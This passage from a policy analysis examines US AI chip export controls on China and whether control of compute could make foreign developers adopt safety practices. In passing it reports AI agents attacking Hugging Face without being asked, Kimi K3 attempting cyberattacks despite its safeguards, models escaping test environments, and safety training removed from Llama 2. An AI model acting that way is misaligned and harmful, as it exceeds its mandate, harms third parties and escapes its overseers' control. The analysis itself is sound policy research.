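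If that is roughly right, the number of lithography machines does not limit Huawei in 2026. Many of those machines are making phone processors, memory and simpler chips, and Huawei still needs high-bandwidth memory for every accelerator it finishes. At two dies per chip, the 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, fewer than the million McGuire assumes for 2026 in his middle forecast. So Fedasiuk and Torres, who warn of a loophole, and McGuire, who thinks Huawei is falling behind, largely agree on how many chips Huawei will make that year. The loophole matters more for the end of the decade, when China may have enough memory to use the machines it already has.

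Stopping new sales would take a long time to have much effect, because China owns several hundred of these machines. Fedasiuk and Torres want allied governments to forbid servicing as well. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site. A servicing ban could therefore reduce Chinese output within a year or two, unless Chinese engineers have learned to maintain the machines themselves.

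### Half the market and a few per cent of Nvidia's output

The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic firms' share of China's AI chip market will rise to 50 per cent in 2026. CSIS cites this as a sign that the controls have driven Chinese buyers to local suppliers. McGuire's comparison with Nvidia seems to point the other way:

| Year | Huawei chips, middle forecast | Huawei chips, high forecast | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high forecast |
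|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

In the middle forecast, Huawei's share falls to 1 per cent by 2027. Its share falls even in the high forecast, where Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia makes more than twice as many chips and each is far more powerful.

Both sets of figures can be right because they compare Chinese output with different totals. TrendForce uses all the AI chips that China buys, while McGuire uses Nvidia's worldwide output. Suppose Nvidia produces 100 units of computing power a year and sells 20 of them to China, and Chinese companies make 4. The domestic share is 4 out of 24, or 17 per cent. If Washington then cuts Nvidia's sales to China to 4 units, the domestic share rises to 50 per cent, although Chinese companies still make only 4 units,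 or 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. China's market is then more self-sufficient, but it gets 8 units of computing power a year instead of 24.

The projection may also overstate Chinese chips' share of computing power. CSIS does not say whether it measures share by number of chips or by spending. If it counts chips, and the average foreign chip is twice as powerful, then Chinese chips could be half the total but provide only a third of the computing power. Such estimates are also likely to miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

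McGuire's figures, by contrast, understate China's percentage because they leave out every Chinese maker except Huawei. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its own chips, which it compares to the H20, and CSIS reports that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips. But the makers left out would together have to match Huawei's entire output just to double China's percentage.

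The market share is relevant to leverage because a Chinese company that has moved its programs to Huawei's chips would lose less from an American cut-off than one that has not. For an ordinary business running a modest model, the value of the best substitute, *s*, may already be close to the value of the American chip, *v*. But for a developer training the largest models, *s* depends on how many chips the developer can get, and China's total output is small compared with what American developers use.

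### Smuggled and rented chips

If Chinese developers had only Chinese chips, an output of 4 per cent of Nvidia's would imply a gap of 25 to 1. But Rhodium Group, which counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms, puts the American lead at only about 6 to 1 before its projections diverge. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the first measures a single year's production and the second measures all installed computing power. Even so, the difference is so large that a good part of the computing power Chinese companies use must come from foreign chips.

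Some of China's AI chips are smuggled. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is around a million chips, if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. The estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on customs records that also include ordinary servers. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced far smaller quantities through public documents, but warns that these almost certainly understate the total.

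Rented chips are probably at least as important. The South China Morning Post, as relayed by the Russian trade site ServerNews, reported in October that Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud services was equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. On that basis, the million chips in his middle forecast for Huawei in 2026 would equal about 600,000 H100s, well below what Chinese companies were already renting.

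The November rule threatens most of this growth. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. This is one of the few estimates of *v* − *s* for a particular developer. Moonshot may have reasons to exaggerate, though, and could probably reduce the effect by renting domestic chips or using smuggled ones. The estimate also shows how much controls on chip sales were weakened by allowing developers to lease the chips instead.

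### Rhodium Group's scenarios

In Rhodium Group's forecasts, if Washington sells access, the American lead in compute peaks at 6 times in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly or 3 times if it grows fast. If Washington enforces the controls, the lead is 12 times in 2027, and by 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly or 5 times if it grows fast. Chinese production becomes the main influence on the lead only towards the end of the period.

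The ratio compares chips installed in the United States with chips available to Chinese firms, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia count on both sides, even though American developers can't use them at the same time. The ratio also leaves out computing power that other companies use to run Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give those models a platform to spread. A Chinese developer that releases an open-weight model needs far less computing power of its own to reach customers abroad, because those customers' suppliers run the model.

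Enforcement leaves the larger lead in 2030 if policy has no effect on Chinese production, but the lead is 5 times either way if production grows quickly only because of enforcement. Most views will fall between these extremes. Let *r* be the chance of fast Chinese production if Washington enforces the controls, and *p* the chance if it sells access. The average lead in 2030 is then 17 − 12*r* under enforcement and 5 − 2*p* under sales. For example, if enforcement raises the chance of fast production from 30 per cent to 80 per cent, the average lead is 7.4 times under enforcement and 4.4 times under sales. The average lead is never smaller under enforcement than under sales, and the two are equal only if enforcement makes fast production certain and selling access rules it out.

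On these figures, the strongest form of the erosion argument produces a tie in 2030. To show more than a tie, a critic has to claim that enforcement would push Chinese production above Rhodium Group's optimistic case, or look beyond 2030, when a larger Chinese industry would keep growing. Both are possible. The forecasts also depend on Washington choosing one policy and keeping to it, but Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is the most likely outcome.

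### The same gap with different leverage

The two cases with a fivefold lead would leave Washington in very different positions. To compare them, we set the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 at 100 and calculate how much Chinese firms would have in each case. We assume the American total is the same under both policies.

| Chinese chip production | Chinese firms' computing power if access is sold | If controls are enforced | Difference |
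|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Fast | 33 | 20 | 13 |

The difference is nearly the same in both rows, so selling access appears to add 13 or 14 units whether Chinese production is slow or fast. With access and slow production, about 14 of the 20 units that Chinese firms use depend on American policy. If Washington withdrew all of that access, the American lead would grow from 5 times to 17 times. With enforcement and fast production, Chinese firms also have 20 units, but Washington has little left to threaten them with because it has already blocked what it can.

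Not all of the 14 units would be useful for bargaining. An H200 already in China keeps working whatever Washington does, whereas a cloud company can switch off a rented chip the same day. Renting therefore gives more leverage than selling, as long as the customer believes that cooperating will keep the service running.

Supporters of a wide gap in compute mostly want something other than leverage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the strategy as pushing China back as far as possible while the United States builds more computing power. This doesn't require China's agreement, but, like any ban, it lets Washington bargain only by offering to ease the restrictions.

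A strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips also needs Beijing's cooperation. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. A simpler explanation is that Beijing did not want its companies to rely on American hardware, though it may have been holding out for still better chips. Yet Chinese companies kept renting large numbers of American chips abroad, where Chinese customs officers could not stop them. By the autumn of 2026, these rentals were probably the largest form of Chinese dependence on American chips that Washington could still end at will. Most of them will end by mid-February 2027 unless BIS grants licences.

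## Can control of compute change how foreign AI developers handle safety?

No foreign AI developer is publicly known to have adopted a safety practice to keep its access to American chips. The US government has attached conditions to chip exports, and one Gulf company changed its business considerably to meet them. But those conditions mostly concerned smuggling, data-centre security and ties with China, so control of compute is largely untested as a way of making foreign developers more careful.

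In this section, "safety practices" means four things a developer can do. It can test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It can publish a risk framework listing the test results that would lead the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. It can protect its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. It can report incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment.

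### Slowing a rival, buying time and changing its conduct

A government that denies chips to a rival's developers may leave them with weaker models. Weaker models limit the harm a careless developer can do, but they don't improve its safety practices.

Control can also give the controller's own developers time to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. As reasons to slow down, the essay cites AI systems beginning to speed up the building of their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a company they had not been asked to attack. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so also has a commercial interest in controls.

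Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast models improve. Amodei also wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills: the MATCH Act, on chip-making machines; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales; and the Chip Security Act, on tracking where chips go. None of these bills would reward a Chinese developer for handling safety better.

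This plan depends on the United States having enough of a lead to slow down. Parrack (2026) thinks it does, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1, while Rhodium Group's count puts it at 6 to 1. Suppose China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research. At 9 to 1, American developers could match that research with half a unit and have 8.5 left for running models, 17 times what China would have left. At 6 to 1, they would have 11 times as much.

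Parrack also estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so the American developer could give half its compute to safety work and still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. But Parrack warns that the lead means little if China can steal the weights of American models or train its own models on their outputs.

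If all this worked, American developers would be more careful and Chinese developers would carry on as before. Changing what Chinese developers do is a third aim, and the only one that requires leverage over their practices. For that leverage to work, the developer has to depend on the chips, and the controller has to ask for a particular practice and be able to verify it. The developer also has to believe that it will lose the chips if it refuses and get them if it complies. All of this has to happen before the developer finds a good enough substitute.

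*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction on the present course. Governments would enforce the halt by controlling chips, but they would first have to agree to build the system, and Barnett and Scher list how to win that agreement as an open question.

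### The argument for governing AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute in this way. Its 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, did not all agree with every claim. The paper first argues that compute is easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Large clusters of chips are also easy to detect because they use so much electricity. Governments can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies can make them.

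Such controls would affect few people directly. By the paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips made in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Only large companies could have afforded to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by a 2023 US executive order. Sastry and colleagues say that renting that much computing power would have cost at least $100 million, and the prices and chip speeds they list imply about $500 million.

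Sastry and colleagues say a government could use its control of compute to see who is training large models, direct computing power towards beneficial projects, or enforce rules. Their most useful proposal for influencing safety practices would require a developer planning a large deployment to submit audit results before renting chips from a cloud company. The cloud company could then cut the developer off if it seemed to be breaking the rules. Sastry and colleagues don't want cloud companies to make these decisions themselves, because the companies earn money by granting access.

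Other ideas in the paper are more speculative. Chips could be designed not to connect into clusters above a certain size, or to require a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews. For the riskiest training runs, several parties might each have to approve the start, much as American nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Sastry and colleagues consider the last proposal suitable only for extreme scenarios, partly because it would give everyone with a veto enormous power.

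The main advocates of compute governance acknowledge its dangers. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and a remote off switch would attract hackers. They also accept a good part of the argument that controls erode leverage. They warn that denying chips to China strengthens its reason to build a supply chain without American involvement, which could over time split the industry in two, "reducing strategic interdependence and the ability to govern AI using compute".

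Most of the paper's mechanisms depend on a regulator having authority over the cloud company or chipmaker. A government could use them on domestic developers, or on foreign ones that rent computing power from its companies. A Chinese developer using Huawei chips in its own data centre would be outside a foreign regulator's authority.

### What Washington has asked for

Four sets of conditions since 2024 show how the United States has tried to use access to chips.

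| Arrangement | Security and alignment | Safety practices | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agreement with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi (April 2024) | Assurances to both governments on security and trade rules | A general promise of responsible AI | G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Security standards for foreign data centres | Protection of model weights | Washington dropped it before companies had to comply |
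| Chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (2025) | Measures against diversion, closer alignment with American security rules, reporting | None announced | Washington approved chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain |
| Rules for H200 sales to China (January 2026) | A cap on sales, screening of customers, no military use | None | Beijing limited purchases |

G42's case is the best evidence that access to chips can change what a foreign company does. In December 2023, while G42 was seeking closer ties with American suppliers, its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with both sides. By February 2024, its investment fund had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. The detailed agreement isn't public, so it is hard to know whether its terms on responsible AI required anything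 specific.

G42 did adopt a safety practice soon afterwards. In May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish risk frameworks, and G42 published its own in February 2025. Perhaps it thought a framework would reassure the Americans who controlled its chip supply. But OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies made the same promise without needing an export licence for their chips, so G42 may simply have wanted to behave like a leading developer.

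The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed in Seoul. Eight months later the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military. The department may have had good grounds, but other Chinese developers could see that a safety promise had not protected Zhipu's access to American technology. That probably lowered *q*, their estimate of the chance that complying would secure supply.

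The Diffusion Rule came closest to requiring a safety practice. It would have required foreign data-centre operators to meet standards for computer security, physical security and staff vetting if they wanted large numbers of chips, and it put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Its purpose was to keep chips and models away from China and other rivals. Such rules can make a model hard to steal, but they don't require developers to test what the model can do.

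The H200 rules require testing only of the chip, whose performance an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm before it goes to China. The reporting requirements in the Gulf deals also cover only chips and who uses them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of the two Gulf companies, and Washington could have used that opportunity to ask for more than it did.

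Washington has once withheld access and seen a developer add safeguards, but the developer was American. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two best models offline for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The department lifted the control after the company added more safeguards, according to a video caption in Zimmermann (2026), *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. The department appears to have influenced a safety practice, but it did so at a company in its own jurisdiction and by controlling finished models rather than chips. With key recovery in the 1990s, the government also had more control over American exporters than over foreign users.

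The European Union asks foreign developers more directly to adopt safety practices. Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act uses compute only to determine which models these duties cover. The EU's leverage comes from access to its market, and a developer that sells mainly in China can do without that access. When these duties began in August 2025, no Chinese developer had signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting them.

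### What Chinese developers do about safety

Since August 2023, China has required companies offering generative AI to its public to assess their models and register them with the authorities. The rules deal mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and much less with weapons or loss of control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed industry commitments that included testing their models for weaknesses. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework that covers severe dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

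Company practice lags behind these documents. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, published experts' safety grades for eight developers. DeepSeek and Zhipu each received a D and Alibaba a D minus, while Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C plus. The American companies Meta and xAI also got Ds despite having far more chips than any Chinese developer, so plentiful compute evidently doesn't make a developer careful. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may not reflect work that Chinese developers do privately or for their own government.

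More recent evidence comes from a July 2026 test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American governments. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot's release notes warned that the model might make unexpected decisions when instructions were unclear, and advised customers to set explicit limits. The disclosure is useful, but it leaves much of the safety work to customers.

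The governments published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot had said it would release the full weights by the 27th. A government with leverage might have asked Moonshot to delay the release and strengthen the safeguards. Moonshot depended on rented foreign chips and reportedly feared losing them, but nothing in Woodward and Rogoyski's account suggests that Washington used this dependence to ask for anything. Washington restricted the rentals four months later.

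None of these Chinese practices can be traced to chip access. The registration rules reflect the Chinese government's domestic concerns, and the Seoul promises came out of a multinational diplomatic process. Amodei mentions one agreement between the two governments on incident reporting, a hotline that the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. Incident reporting is one of the four practices, but a hotline between governments does not require developers to report incidents. China may have hoped for better access to chips in return, but neither the announcement's timing nor Amodei's account shows that.

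Chip scarcity may even have made safety worse by encouraging developers to publish their model weights. A developer short of chips can still reach foreign customers this way, but it can no longer keep the weights secure, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single chip. Chinese developers also publish weights to win users and attention, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed.

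### Checking compliance

Suppose Washington did make safety a condition. Records of chip use would tell it surprisingly little about whether a developer was complying.

| Practice | What would show compliance | What records of chip use would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Results that outsiders can repeat on the same model | Evidence that a large model exists and needs testing |
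| Risk framework | The document, and later decisions that follow it | Almost nothing |
| Protection of weights | Inspection of data centres and of staff access | Signs that chips have moved or someone has tampered with them |
| Incident reporting | A witness who does not work for the developer | Perhaps an unexplained burst of activity |

The best evidence for most of these comes from people with access to the model or the company. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access would provide that evidence, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to admit American evaluators, and Beijing would be unlikely to allow it. Testing a finished model is much easier to arrange. Government testers in London and Washington assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

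Records of chip use are more useful for finding undeclared training runs. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, because they show how many chips a customer rents and for how long. In cooperative settings, software has also distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power and network use. No one has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also divide a training run among several providers.

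Counting operations on the chip itself needs more research. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks on a chip each use up an allowance as the chip works. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and a hostile owner could probably alter the readings. Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed. For now, governments rely on figures that developers report about themselves.

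Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in *Part III* of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A second processor sits in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and checks what the chip does. It could prove to outsiders that a training run followed agreed rules, or stop one that didn't. In principle, this could connect compute directly to safety practices, because the rules might require certain tests before training continues.

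But a rival state would have to trust the device. China has already raised security concerns about the H20, an ordinary Nvidia chip. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and expect similar fears about governance chips. One remedy is to use two checking processors, one designed by each side, and shut the chip down if their results differ. Another is for each side to design the protective case for the other's chips.

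Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Examining one device in every thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, and a more than 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. Sampling should therefore work well against a secret training run, which would need a large number of fake devices. Stealing a finished model might need only one, which inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching.

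BIS could set a condition on rented chips without any of this. It could license data centres with Chinese customers only if those customers give outside testers access to their models before release. Existing data centres above the new threshold need licences by mid-February 2027, whereas Ansari's timetable for special chips runs until at least late 2031. The test results would be hard to fake if the testers ran the tests themselves, though they would show only part of a developer's conduct.

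### Making the threat and the promise believable

The threat to withdraw compute is most credible when the chips are rented, but even then the seller may resist. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November 2026, after the reports came out. For months, a developer watching this might reasonably have thought it could ignore US rules.

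Chinese developers cannot win relief from the US chip controls by adopting a safety practice, because the US government has never said which practice would earn it. The official reasons for the controls are China's military and surveillance, so a Chinese developer could test every model, publish every result and still be unable to buy the best chips.

By the earlier formula, a buyer accepts a demand only if its cost is below (*p* + *q* − 1)(*v* − *s*). Suppose American chips are worth 100 more to a developer than its substitute (*v* − *s*). The developer is 90 per cent sure it will lose the chips if it refuses (*p*), but sees only a 30 per cent chance that complying will secure them (*q*). The limit is then 20, so it might publish a framework at a cost of 5 or accept outside tests at 15, but not foreign inspectors at 60. Raising *p* to 100 per cent would lift the limit only to 30, whereas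 raising *q* to 80 per cent instead would lift it to 70, enough for the inspectors.

The demands that ask least of developers are therefore the easiest to win, but they are also the easiest for developers to meet without changing what they do. Publishing a framework takes little effort if the developer never acts on it. Outside testing seems a better demand, since it still asks fairly little of the developer and produces information that the developer does not control.

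Offering relief from controls conflicts with the plan to keep a lead and use it to slow AI development. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, offering China another half unit cuts the lead from 9 times to 6. Amodei wants to keep the controls, so he would have few chips to offer. Supporters of his position can reply that a losing rival has more reason to accept a joint slowdown, and that giving away the advantage before negotiations would remove that reason. This argument is sensible but incomplete, because at some point in the negotiations the rival will ask for something in return.

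Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual deal. This proposal is a true use of leverage because it seeks to change China's conduct, though it targets the pace of development rather than testing or security. Their argument also suggests that a threat alone would not be enough, because the deal would have to give China some prospect of catching up.

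Moonshot might gladly accept outside tests to keep its rented chips, but Beijing could forbid Chinese companies to accept American safety conditions, just as it kept them from buying H200s that many of them probably wanted. Beijing would find it easier to tolerate tests that British, Singaporean or Chinese testers could run than tests that only Americans could.

### Better algorithms and open models

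Better algorithms let developers train equally good models with less compute, and open models let them start with someone else's work. Some people therefore doubt that chips will matter enough to influence how foreign developers handle safety. Sastry and colleagues accept that such progress makes compute harder to govern every year, but they argue that developers with more compute can use the better algorithms too. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls, while the compute needed for the best model in the world keeps rising, so only a few developers can build it.

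*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that most algorithmic advances spread quickly between the two countries, through publication or theft. If both sides soon have the same algorithms, the difference between their best models will depend mainly on chips. Open weights also help advances spread, since American developers can download and study Chinese models.

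This reply works for a developer that wants to compete with the best, because *v* then rises with *s* and a threat to withhold chips still matters. It doesn't work for a developer content with last year's performance, as many companies that only want to sell a cheap, useful model may be.

It also does not help with dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model that can help design a pathogen takes 100 units of computing power to train today, and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with 10 units will be able to train such a model in a little over two years. An American rival with 90 units will have a far better model by then, but that will not make the weaker one less dangerous. Specialised models may need even less computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the computing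 power that Sastry and colleagues give for GPT-4.

Control of compute could therefore influence how the largest developers handle their newest models, but only until smaller developers can build models with the same abilities. Sastry and colleagues recommend using the time before then, and the most powerful computers, to develop defences against models that nobody will be able to control through chips.
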